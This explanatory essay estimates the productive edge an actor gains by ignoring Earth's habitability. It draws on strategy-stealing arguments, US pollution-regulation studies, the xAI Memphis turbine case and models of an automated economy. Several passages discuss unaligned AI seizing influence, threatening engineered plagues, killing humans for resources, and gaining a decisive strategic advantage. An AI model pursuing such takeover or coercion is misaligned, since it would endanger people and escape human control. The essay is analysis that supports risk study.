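# How much an actor gains by ignoring environmental constraints

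## The question and how to measure the edge

An actor that does not need Earth to stay habitable can burn any fuel, clear any land, and release as much heat and waste as its machines give off. People, and any AI systems working for them, have to leave some fuel in the ground and some land alone, pay for filters and treatment plants, and build more slowly. The resulting difference in productive power is the environmental edge. A mild form is familiar from trade policy, where firms under strict pollution rules compete with firms under lax ones. The extreme form appears in writing about advanced AI, because a machine economy would have little use for clean air or a stable climate, and might grow fast enough for small differences in productive power to matter.

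A constrained actor keeps Earth habitable for humans, even when that is slower or more expensive. An unconstrained actor ignores damage to habitability when it chooses how to produce. It picks the cheapest or fastest method, which is sometimes a dirty one, but it need not be hostile and has no wish to pollute for its own sake.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

There is a general argument that an edge like this shouldn't matter much. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those of the people who built it) controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. He hoped that humans would then end up with at least 99% of the universe's resources, in expectation, because they could be split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively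 as the AI does, each should end up with the same share as the AI, giving humans 99% in total.

The key premise is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can use an analogous one and gain about as much. Christiano wants this influence to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to do with it, since they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Using an analogous strategy doesn't require spying. When the commenter Wei Dai objected that an AI might hide its plans, Christiano answered that the aligned AI would run the same kind of search that found the plan.

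He took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves it for a simple case. Each player picks an action and then receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric: if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. If one coalition is 99 times as large as its opponent, it can divide itself into 99 teams of the opponent's size and have each team independently draw its actions from the distribution that the opponent uses. Nothing distinguishes the 100 teams, so they all have the same expected share, and the opponent can expect at most 1/100 of the total.

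The guarantee is weak for any coalition without a very large majority. A coalition with 60% of the players can form only one team as big as its opponent, so the theorem guarantees it only half the payoff. The theorem guarantees nothing to a coalition with less than half the players, and Taylor constructs a game in which any majority can take nearly all the payoff. A constrained actor that falls into the minority therefore loses even this theoretical protection.

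Taylor also saw a problem with applying the result outside the game. The right way for an actor to gather resources depends on its circumstances, such as its location. Copying a rival therefore has to mean copying how the rival turns its circumstances into a plan, and she did not think it was obvious how to define that.

### Why a living planet breaks the symmetry

Needing a habitable Earth is a difference in circumstances. Nothing physical stops the constrained actor from building the same furnace as its rival. Both would get power from it, but the constrained actor would also lose some of what it wanted the power for. If it copies the move, the two actors may still divide the resources evenly, but the constrained actor will have wrecked its home. If it declines, it has fewer moves than its rival, and Taylor's symmetry no longer holds.

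Wei Dai described a trap of this sort in his replies to Christiano. In it, an unaligned AI uses up resources that matter for human goals to get resources that matter for its own, the aligned AI copies it, and people find out too late what they needed. He then set the case aside because Christiano intended copying only as an interim measure, before anyone reaches most of the universe's resources. That answer works for distant galaxies, but an industrial race could ruin a biosphere during the interim.

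Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail. Ordinary pollution is not among them, though some come close. Under "recklessness", he noted that an actor indifferent to the world's destruction has productive but risky strategies that careful actors can't copy. He didn't think this was a big deal, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. His reason concerns extinction and leaves open how much more an actor can produce by polluting.

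Christiano's entry on "other preferences" is more relevant. If humans spend only a tenth of their resources on influencing the future and the AI spends everything, the AI might finish with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He called this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. He was less comfortable about preferences over how one acquires resources, because an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. He thought that strong scruples would probably violate strategy-stealing "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". Keeping Earth habitable is one such scruple, since it restricts how one acquires resources. He expected the effect of scruples to be small, but said he wasn't confident and gave no estimate.

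Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the failures Christiano listed into categories, added that a small group has less reason than a large one to contribute to a public good, such as a low risk of extinction. The small group benefits just as much when others contribute, so it can end up with more than its share of resources. A habitable planet is also a public good, and an actor that places no value on it has even less reason to contribute.

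Christiano concluded that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to act on. He also observed that a large majority doesn't need to copy a minority's bad behaviour if it can stop it. This argument only applies to a group that starts with the majority. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post, agreed that humans with 99% of resources and solved alignment would probably keep those resources, but was unsure how the world would get into that position. He usually worried about scenarios in which developers fail to solve alignment and deploy the systems anyway.

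Bargaining might remove the edge. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* distinguishes competition that leaves everybody worse off from competition that favours some values over others. In an arms race, all sides would like smaller arsenals, so all have a reason to make a deal. Carlsmith contrasts this with "locusts", imagined agents that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody could persuade it not to, because it wants to burn. The unconstrained actor, unlike a locust, is indifferent to Earth, so a constrained actor could in principle pay it to run clean. The lowest price it should accept is the size of the edge, since that is what it would give up.

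The edge discussed so far comes from producing more by taking no care. An unconstrained actor can also gain a separate advantage by harming rivals who need the biosphere. Christiano's example is an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague or destroy ecosystems that people rely on. Carlsmith likewise lists the need to protect frail biological humans as a "unique vulnerability" of good values. An actor can make such threats without a lead in output, so estimates of the productive edge don't limit the size of this advantage. Christiano noted that people may also be able to threaten an AI, since machines depend on complex infrastructure that people could attack.

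### Guesses at the cost of care

Christiano later gave a rough figure for the productive side, in a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*. Soares had argued that an indifferent AI would kill everyone, partly because it would consume the biosphere for energy. He recalled, without redoing the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area, and it can only be burned once. Christiano called this a rounding error next to the delay from keeping Earth livable while industry expands, which he guessed would be "more like a month than a year". He put the extra resources an AI could get by killing humans at between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

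Ryan Greenblatt reached similar numbers in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, but this could mean keeping them in a shelter while the oceans boil. Preserving Earth would require giving up more, he writes, though still probably less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Neither he nor Christiano shows a calculation, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort.

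These fractions are tiny because they compare a short delay with everything a civilisation could ever use. Christiano says in the same comment that going a couple of days faster gains society almost nothing, but can give one actor a much larger share of the total. Greenblatt also makes an exception for several AIs in an industrial race that they can't coordinate to slow down. So losing a month could be negligible for civilisation but serious for the actor that loses it, depending on how fast its rival is growing.

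### Capacity, growth and access

Three quantities are worth estimating for each actor. Productive capacity is how much the actor can produce at a given moment. The growth rate, g, is how fast that capacity rises. After t years, output is multiplied by e^(gt), so it doubles every 0.69/g years, or every 23 years for an economy growing at 3% a year. Access to resources is the total energy, land and matter the actor can eventually use, which limits how large it can grow.

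Environmental constraints can lower an actor's output or slow its growth. A level cost lowers output by a fixed share that stays the same over time. If clean production lowers output by 5%, the constrained actor produces 95 units for every 100 its rival produces, this year and in a hundred years. A growth gap, written Δg, is the difference between the two actors' yearly growth rates, and its effect compounds for as long as the gap lasts.

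Let s0 be the constrained actor's share of the two actors' combined output at the start. Its output grows as s0·e^(gt) and its rival's as (1 − s0)·e^((g+Δg)t). Dividing the constrained actor's output by the sum, and cancelling the common factor e^(gt), gives its share at time t:

s(t) = s0 / (s0 + (1 − s0)e^(Δg·t))

If two actors start equal, a permanent 5% level cost reduces the constrained actor's share of their combined size to 0.95/1.95, or 48.7%. A growth gap of 2 percentage points a year instead multiplies the rival's relative size by e^0.2, about 1.22, over ten years, which reduces the constrained actor's share to 1/2.22, or 45%. The growth gap reduces that share by more than the level cost does after about two and a half years.

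| Handicap, from an equal start | Share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level cost of 5% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Level cost of 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Growth gap of 0.5 points | 48.8% | 43.8% | 37.8% |
| Growth gap of 2 points | 45.0% | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Growth gap of 10 points | 26.9% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

A 2-point growth gap does as much damage in 35 years as losing half of all output, and the damage keeps growing. A large initial majority delays the point at which a rival catches up. Starting from Christiano's 99%, a constrained actor facing a 2-point gap would still hold 93% after a century, and its rival would need about 230 years to draw level. With a 10-point gap, the rival would need 46 years. The formula assumes steady growth rates, but a lead could widen sooner if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger.

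An actor that starts its expansion a month late, and then grows as fast as its rival, stays a month behind and loses one month's growth. At 3% a year, that is a quarter of one percent of output. In an economy that doubles every year it is 5.6%, which reduces a half share of the two actors' combined output to 48.6%. If the economy doubles every month, the late starter has half its rival's output and a third of the total. So the month's delay that Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind could be trivial or severe, depending on a growth rate that neither of them specifies.

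Environmental care can lower an actor's output by a fixed percentage or slow its growth, depending on whether the resources come out of consumption or investment, and it is easy to mistake the second effect for the first. Suppose that environmental care takes 5% of output. If this comes out of consumption, and investment and technical progress continue as before, the loss stays at 5%. But in an automated economy where factories build more factories and reinvest everything they make, using 5% of output for pollution control leaves 5% less to build with, so the stock of factories grows 5% more slowly. If two such actors start at the same size and only one is constrained, then by the time the unconstrained actor has doubled ten times, it is 1.41 times as large as its rival, and the constrained actor's share of their combined total has fallen from 50% to 41%.

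In this last calculation, care slows growth by a fixed proportion, so the loss depends on how many times the economy doubles, whether that takes two centuries or two years. A gap in percentage points is harder to interpret because its significance depends on the growth rate. Two points are two thirds of all growth in an economy growing at 3% a year, but less than 3% of growth in an economy that doubles annually.

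Access to resources also limits growth. Suppose each actor can expand to at most 1,000 times its starting size, and the unconstrained actor grows at 30% a year while the constrained one grows at 28%. The unconstrained actor reaches its ceiling after 23 years, when the constrained actor's share is at its lowest, 39%. About 20 months later the constrained actor reaches its own ceiling, and the split is even again. If both actors reach the same ceiling before the leader can act on its lead, the difference in growth rates stops mattering.

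Both of those conditions can fail. The ceilings may differ, because an actor that must leave Earth alone has fewer resources to use. Its ceiling is much lower if only Earth has usable resources, but very slightly lower if the whole solar system is open, since Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The leader may also use its temporary lead to attack or to claim resources the other was counting on, especially if it has what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. How much a lead is worth in a fight depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80% chance that defence dominates in space. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, was surprised at how often people tell him they are confident about it.

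## What environmental rules cost firms today

Economists have measured the advantage of avoiding environmental constraints only among ordinary firms under stricter or looser pollution rules, and much of the evidence comes from the United States. These firms depend on human workers, and the rules require far less of them than a much larger industry might have to do to keep Earth habitable.

### Polluting plants under the Clean Air Act

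The 1970 amendments to the US Clean Air Act created something close to a natural experiment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set national limits on ozone, sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and particulates, and each year every county passes or fails on each pollutant. In a county that fails, a plant that emits the pollutant and wants to expand must reach the lowest achievable emission rate, whatever that costs, and someone in the county must cut emissions to offset the new ones. In a county that passes, large new plants still need good pollution-control equipment, but regulators take the cost into account.

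Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used these yearly verdicts to estimate the cost of strict rules. They had nearly 1.2 million yearly records of manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1993. For each record, they calculated total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given quantity of labour, capital, materials and energy. A scrubber or a compliance officer counts as an input but makes nothing the plant can sell, so productivity falls when a plant has to pay for one.

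The economists compared the same polluting plants in years when their county failed and years when it passed, then subtracted the change at cleaner plants in the same places. Simply comparing failing counties with passing ones would mislead, because failing counties tend to be urban and their plants may be more productive for other reasons. Subtracting the change at cleaner plants helps account for events such as a local recession, which hits both kinds of plant, while the rules fall mainly on the polluters. Ozone also drifts for hundreds of miles, which helps the comparison because a county can fail due to the weather and factories elsewhere.

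One study found that strict rules lowered the productivity of polluting plants by 2.6%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. With different controls, the estimated loss ranged from 2.3% to 4.4%.

They think 2.6% is too low for two reasons, and they roughly correct for both. First, plants report revenue, so a plant that raises prices to cover its compliance costs looks more productive than it is. In ready-mixed concrete, where the census also records cubic yards, prices rose by 2.7% under strict rules and masked most of an estimated 3.3% fall in physical productivity (not statistically significant by itself). Across manufacturing, industries pass on about 35% of a productivity loss as higher prices, so the true loss is nearer 2.6/0.65, or 4.0%. Second, the worst-affected plants close and drop out of the data. Allowing for them raises the estimate to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a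 year in 2010 dollars, which is 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

Even the 4.8% figure is only the added cost of strict rules compared with looser ones. Plants in counties that met air-quality standards were also regulated, as were some plants in the "clean" comparison group, so a polluter that escaped air regulation altogether would gain more than this.

Losses also varied widely around the average. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% of their productivity and nonferrous metals plants lost 6.3%, while most other industries showed no clear effect. A furniture assembler would gain almost nothing by ignoring air rules. An actor that wanted to build factories and power plants as fast as possible would need a lot of metal and chemicals, so its gain could be well above average.

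### The effect on national growth

Jorgenson and Wilcoxen (1990), in *Environmental Regulation and U.S. Economic Growth*, estimated the cost to a whole country by building a model of the US economy with 35 industries and running it with and without pollution controls. They concluded that the controls lowered long-run national output by 2.59% and reduced annual growth by 0.191 percentage points over 1973–85, while the economy was adjusting. US growth had dropped from 3.7% a year before 1973 to 2.5% after it, so the controls account for about a sixth of the slowdown. Edward Denison had earlier estimated a reduction of only 0.07 points, but he didn't model how the rules affect investment.

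A firm that has to buy pollution equipment with every new furnace pays more for the same useful capacity, so it builds less. When Jorgenson and Wilcoxen removed all the environmental rules from their model, the price of investment goods fell by 4.5% and the capital stock rose by 3.8%. Mandatory investment by industry reduced output by 1.29%, more than the 0.73% lost to the daily cost of running the equipment. Controls on vehicle emissions reduced it by another 0.75%. The three figures add up to more than the total loss because they overlap slightly.

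In the model, the loss of 0.191 percentage points of growth a year is temporary. Over twelve years it adds up to 2.3%, which is most of the long-run loss of 2.59%. The economy finishes most of its adjustment within two decades and then grows about as fast with the rules as without them. If the 0.191-point gap had lasted for a century instead, the unregulated economy would have ended up 21% larger.

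New rules can start another adjustment. *The Economic Impact of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Jorgenson and Wilcoxen, 1993) estimated that the next round of US legislation would cost a further 0.6% of national output. If a country keeps tightening its rules, these small losses could look like a slight but permanent reduction in growth. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on the U.S. Economy* (Ferris, Garbaccio and colleagues, 2017), a review by EPA economists, reports that early studies generally found measurable but not severe effects on the national economy.

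Jorgenson and Wilcoxen left out the benefits of cleaner air, including any benefits to production. This is a serious omission when judging whether a law is worthwhile. It matters less when comparing a human society with a rival made of machines, because polluted air doesn't make the rival's workers sick.

### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can raise productivity growth because they push firms to make their operations more efficient. If this claim, known as the Porter hypothesis, held generally, the gain from ignoring environmental rules would be small or even negative.

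Greenstone and colleagues found a little evidence that environmental rules can make plants more productive. Paper mills became 2.5% more productive under strict rules, and plants that emit carbon monoxide also improved when regulators tightened the limits on that gas. But the carbon monoxide result came almost entirely from oil refineries, and it disappeared when the economists narrowed their definition of heavy polluters to exclude refining. It also shrank by more than half and lost statistical significance when they counted effects over three years. Refineries lost about as much productivity from sulphur dioxide rules as they gained from carbon monoxide rules. The average effect across all polluting plants was clearly negative.

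Jorgenson and Wilcoxen can't help settle this, because they assumed that pollution equipment does nothing for its owner except satisfy the law. In any case, a Porter gain would give a regulated firm little advantage over an unconstrained rival, because if a cleaner process is also cheaper, the rival can adopt it voluntarily.

### Do strict rules drive industry away?

A firm can also respond to strict rules by moving. During the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, opponents predicted that US and Canadian manufacturers would leave for Mexico, where environmental rules were lax. Good evidence supports a milder effect inside the United States. Greenstone (2001), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, studied manufacturing using the same county designations, and he and his colleagues later cited this line of work as linking strict rules to lower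 employment, investment and shipments. Polluting plants in failing counties were also about 10% more likely to close in a given year.

Some of this is a transfer between counties, since a company that builds its new plant one county over reduces the first county's output but not the country's. Comparisons of US counties also don't measure how much production went abroad. Jorgenson and Wilcoxen's model gives only an indirect hint that US competitiveness would have been slightly higher without pollution controls, as foreign goods would have been 1.3% cheaper for Americans.

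Relocation matters more when the two places are rivals, because a plant that moves takes output from one and adds it to the other. Competition also limits how much of their costs firms can pass on to customers. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a regulated concrete plant mostly competes with neighbours under the same rules and can raise its prices. A regulated aluminium smelter that sells on the world market is much less able to raise its prices.

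### The gas turbines near Memphis

For AI companies, delay may cost more than the extra expenses described so far, which fall on firms that keep producing. Casey Handmer, who runs the synthetic fuel company Terraform Industries, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *China is killing the US on energy* that electricity makes up about a tenth of the cost of serving an AI model's users. On that figure, a rule that raised the price of power by half would raise the cost of the service by about 5%, while delaying the power would leave very expensive chips idle. Handmer thinks the big AI companies hardly care what power costs as long as they can get it.

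xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has acted accordingly. It bought a building in Memphis for its first large data centre and brought in gas turbines by truck. The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, said that as many as 35 of them had no permit. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*, xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

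For its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports the NAACP's allegation that xAI installed 27 turbines there between 1 August and 18 December 2025, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. The site had 59 turbines by July 2026 and 69 by October.

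The dispute is over whether these machines needed air permits. xAI argues that they didn't, because they sit on trailers, which makes them mobile sources. Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted in 2025 that they were temporary and needed no permit, and it maintains that they comply with state rules. It allows such units to run for 12 months. It then gave some of them five more months because the permanent turbines were late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The EPA had disagreed with xAI about the mobile exemption in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

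The permanent plant does have a permit, which Mississippi approved on 10 March 2026 for 41 turbines. In a statement carried by Webull (2026), the company points to this permit and says it also adjusts its operations to reduce noise for the neighbours. Its critics have appealed against the permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents them, objects in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* that approval came only three weeks after a contentious public hearing and relied on faulty pollution data.

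The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines on 14 April 2026. It estimated that the first 27 could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and later estimated that the larger site could emit more than 5,000 tons. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case on national security grounds because the Pentagon uses xAI's models. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also refused xAI's own request to dismiss, and ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan. The case can go ahead, but she has not yet decided whether to order a shutdown in the meantime or what penalties xAI might owe.

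#### How much time the turbines bought

By a rough estimate, waiting for the March 2026 permit before starting anything would have delayed xAI's first turbine by a little over seven months and the last of the original 27 by just under three. This assumes permanent turbines would have been ready on the day of the permit, but they weren't. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company planned to replace its unpermitted units with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least another year. Compared with waiting for that plant, the head start could reach two years.

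Not all of this gain comes from avoiding a permit. Trailer-mounted turbines can also be delivered quickly, while some large turbines have a waiting list of more than five years, and a company that had applied earlier might have run the same trailers legally. The gain over waiting for grid power depends on when the local utility could have supplied another 500 megawatts, so it can't be calculated from the permit dates.

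Patel guessed, and Handmer agreed, that the chips for a five-gigawatt data centre cost about $250 billion. At that price, 495 megawatts can run roughly $25 billion of chips. If the chips last five years, each idle month wastes about $400 million of their value. The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the court counts one violation a day, that is under $4 million a month, or less than 1% of what the delay would cost, and a company in a hurry would readily pay it. A court order to switch off the turbines would be a greater deterrent because it could leave the chips idle.

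### When rules slow clean power

Handmer doesn't think environmental rules generally favour clean energy. He says a developer who wants to put solar panels on private desert land will probably trigger the National Environmental Policy Act and face a four-year review. He describes an industrial plot between a rocket test stand and a chemical plant where a biologist found a tuft of grass. This blocked the panels because a bee that might one day be endangered sometimes eats that kind of grass. He says paving the same land would have needed a less stringent review. He would exempt solar from review, or let developers set money aside to remove the panels after 20 years.

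Handmer has an interest here, since his company's synthetic fuel depends on cheap solar power. The Act applies to decisions by federal agencies, so a private project falls under it only if it needs something like a federal permit, money or land. Handmer supports his view by noting that Texas installs ten times as much solar as California, but the two states differ in more than their rules.

His basic point holds despite these doubts. He estimates that a solar-powered data centre with very reliable supply needs about ten acres per megawatt, so replacing the first 27 Southaven turbines would take around 5,000 acres. If that much solar needs four years of paperwork while a trailer of gas turbines can run for a year without a permit, the rules push a hurried company towards gas. A constrained actor has to keep Earth habitable, but it doesn't have to keep every existing procedure meant to do that.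 Some of the current burden on firms comes from badly designed rules, which a constrained actor could drop without giving up any protection that matters.

### Level costs, growth gaps and automated industry

Most of these costs lower the level of output or productivity without slowing its later growth. The 2.59% loss that Jorgenson and Wilcoxen estimate changes an even split between two actors to about 49.4% against 50.6%, and the split then stays there. The 4.8% loss at polluting plants is also a drop in level, although Greenstone and colleagues followed the effect of a failing verdict for only two further years and could have missed a gradual slowing of growth. Some economists, such as Thomas Osang, report growth losses instead. He estimates that environmental rules lowered productivity growth in US manufacturing by roughly 0.3%. Such figures are hard to classify, because a one-off loss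 that arrives over several years looks like slower growth until it is complete.

Permit delays can either set a company back once or slow its growth. Suppose a company doubles its computing power with each new site, and each site takes 12 months to build. If it applies for the next permit while it is still building, a seven-month wait sets it back once at most. If each wait begins only when the previous site is finished, every doubling takes 19 months instead of 12, and the company's computing power grows by about 55% a year instead of 100%. Its continuous growth rate, g, falls from 69% a year to 44%. This 25-point gap is more than a hundred times the one Jorgenson and Wilcoxen found.

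In an automated economy, the cost in the national estimate might not level off. In Jorgenson and Wilcoxen's model, the supply of labor effectively fixes the long-run size of the economy. When equipment becomes more expensive, each worker has somewhat less of it, and then the loss stops growing. Factories that build more factories would not be limited by a fixed workforce, so the same cost would slow their growth. Equipment costs 4.5% less without the rules, so an actor that ignores them can build 4.7% more of it with the same resources in every round of reinvestment.

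Delays also cost more when growth is fast. If a review delays growth by four years, an economy growing at 3% a year ends up 11% smaller than it would have been, and one that doubles every year ends up at a sixteenth of the size.

These studies cover marginal rules, which mostly require a firm to add a filter, switch to a cleaner grade of fuel or adjust a process. They don't cover rules that take away a whole source of energy. The limits that Greenstone and colleagues studied applied to four pollutants, not including carbon dioxide. A plant could burn any amount of coal if it cleaned the smoke, so even the corrected 4.8% leaves out the cost of doing without fossil fuels.

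## An automated economy that gives up fossil fuels

Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, estimated in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) how much giving up fossil fuels would slow an economy where machines do all the work. By his estimate, such an economy could double in under eleven months with fossil fuels, but would need about a year and a half with solar panels and batteries. This difference in growth would last as long as fossil fuels stayed cheap.

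### How purchase records give a growth rate

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and government economists compile the answers into input-output tables. The entry for aluminium smelting might list the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder used the tables for 2017, which divide the economy into 398 industries.

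An economy with a single industry shows how a growth rate follows from such records. Suppose machines worth $100 make $100 of goods a year. Production uses up $40 of the goods as materials and fuel, and another $10 replaces machines that wear out. If the owners turn the remaining $50 into new machines, the stock of machines grows by 50% a year. Now suppose a cleaner process needs $125 of machines for the same output. Wear rises to $12.50, which leaves $47.50 to invest, and growth falls to 47.5/125, or 38%. In general,

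g = (1 − a − d)/b

where a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the equipment behind each dollar of yearly output.

With 398 industries, a, d and b become matrices A, D and B, which record how much of every good each industry needs. If v lists the industries' outputs and they all grow at the same rate g, supply matches demand when

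v = Av + Dv + gBv

Only one value of g solves this with positive output in every industry. Economists call it the von Neumann growth rate. It is the fastest the economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

The solution also determines each industry's share of output. In the fastest-growing economy, construction makes up 19.5% of output instead of today's 4.7%, and machinery 17.1% instead of 1.1%. The share of primary metals rises elevenfold.

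Binder repeated a simpler version of the calculation for other rich countries, leaving out two with unreliable data, and found broadly similar rates. They ranged from 0.39 a year for Germany to 0.68 for France, with the United States at 0.54. But the difference between Germany and France is almost as large as the one between clean and dirty energy.

### Machines in place of workers

Today's economy can't grow at these rates because nobody would be available to staff the new factories. Binder removes this limit by adding two industries, one that builds robots and one that runs data centres. Every other industry then buys from them instead of paying wages.

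He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, because it can work around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. To estimate the cost of computing, he starts from Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 calculations per second would plausibly match a human brain. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could then replace about 130 workers, at roughly $3,300 each. Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range that spans four orders of magnitude.

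If labour were free, the economy could grow at 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and computing lowers this to 0.79. Both figures assume emergency utilization, where every plant runs day and night, as it might in wartime, stopping only for things like maintenance. At today's working hours, the 0.79 falls to 0.56.

In the tables of *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 if robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. Giving up fossil fuels reduces growth by about the same amount. This seems to contradict Binder's statement that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

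### The cost of clean power

To model an economy without fossil fuels, Binder took cost estimates for solar, wind, batteries and nuclear power from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and broke each estimate down into the goods required, such as steel and electronics. He then removed coal, oil and gas from every industry's purchases and replaced every three units of fuel energy with one unit of electricity, because electric motors waste much less energy than engines. This raised total demand for electricity by 42%. He ran the model at emergency utilization, with robots and computing at their central costs.

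| Energy supply | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18.5 months |

Clean power slows growth because it needs more equipment up front. A gas plant takes few resources to build and then burns fuel for decades, while a solar farm needs almost all of its resources before it produces anything. In an economy that doubles every year, tying up resources early sacrifices a lot of growth.

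The growth rate depends heavily on the projected cost of clean power. At 2023 costs, solar with batteries supports growth of only 0.37 a year, a doubling time of 22 months. This is presumably what Binder means when he says that an electrified economy would double in "closer to two years than one" at today's costs. At projected 2035 costs, the rate rises to 0.49. He does not project any improvement in fossil technology over the same period.

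Some of his simplifications probably make clean power look better than it is. The three-to-one replacement suits vehicles, but an electric furnace saves much less energy than an electric motor, and this economy would make a lot of metal. He also assumes that each clean option powers the whole grid by itself, and he leaves out the cost of extra transmission or backup. On the other hand, a mix of sources might need fewer batteries than solar alone. Wind reaches 0.65 at 2030 costs, and solar without batteries reaches 0.68, although neither could run factories day and night by itself.

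### A race from equal starts

Suppose two automated economies start at the same size, one running on fossil fuels and growing at a rate of 0.79 a year, the other running on solar power and batteries and growing at 0.45. After five years the fossil economy has grown 52-fold and the solar economy 9.5-fold, so the fossil economy is e^(0.34 × 5), or about 5.5, times as large. The solar economy's share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 15%. The gap between the growth rates is 34 percentage points a year, compared with the slowdown of 0.191 points a year that Jorgenson and Wilcoxen attributed to US pollution controls.

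The solar economy grows 57% as fast as the fossil one, so it falls behind by a factor of about 1.35 each time the fossil economy doubles. After ten such doublings, it is about a twentieth the size of the fossil economy.

Construction delays would reduce the gap between the fossil and solar economies, because a delay slows a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. In a single-industry economy, if equipment starts working T years after its owners commit the resources for it, the growth rate falls from r to g, where g·e^(gT) = r. A six-month delay lowers the fossil rate from 0.79 to 0.59 and the solar rate from 0.45 to 0.37. The fossil economy's lead after five years is then about 2.9 to 1 instead of 5.5 to 1.

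This assumes that both actors wait equally long. If environmental reviews added another six months to each of the constrained actor's projects, its growth would fall again, to 0.33. Delays might matter even more for nuclear plants, since they are large and slow to build. A two-year delay on all structures reduces growth in Binder's fossil economy from 0.79 to 0.49. His figure of 0.50 for nuclear includes no such delay.

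The race also assumes that both economies already have the right mix of industries for rapid growth. Today's US economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery for that. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take roughly four years to double after full automation, and about half as long to double again. Energy is the slowest of the essential sectors to expand, partly because power plants need so much equipment. This could make the transition especially hard for a constrained actor, which needs more electricity and more equipment to generate it. Binder modelled the transition only with today's techniques, so he did not estimate this extra delay.

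### When the oil runs short

The fossil economy can't keep growing at 0.79 for long if it depends on oil. Binder estimates that people have already extracted 1,572 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Building the world's existing factories, roads and other capital took about 500 billion barrels. Quadrupling that capital would take about 1,500 billion more, which is all the remaining recoverable oil.

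Growing at 0.79 a year, the fossil economy expands fourfold in 21 months. By then it is only about 1.8 times the size of the solar economy. If oil and gas then become five times as costly to extract, the fossil economy's growth rate drops to 0.58 a year, and the gap between the two growth rates narrows to 0.13.

| Constrained actor's power source | Lead after 5 years if fossil costs never rise | Lead after 5 years if oil and gas costs rise at fourfold expansion |
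|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries | 5.5 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Nuclear | 4.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

In practice, costs would rise gradually as producers moved to worse deposits, so the lead at the fourfold mark would be somewhat smaller. Oil might also run short sooner. In an appendix, Binder adds the oil that trucks, chemical plants and furnaces would burn during the expansion, and concludes that oil can't support much more than a doubling of today's capital. The lead after one doubling is about 1.35 to 1.

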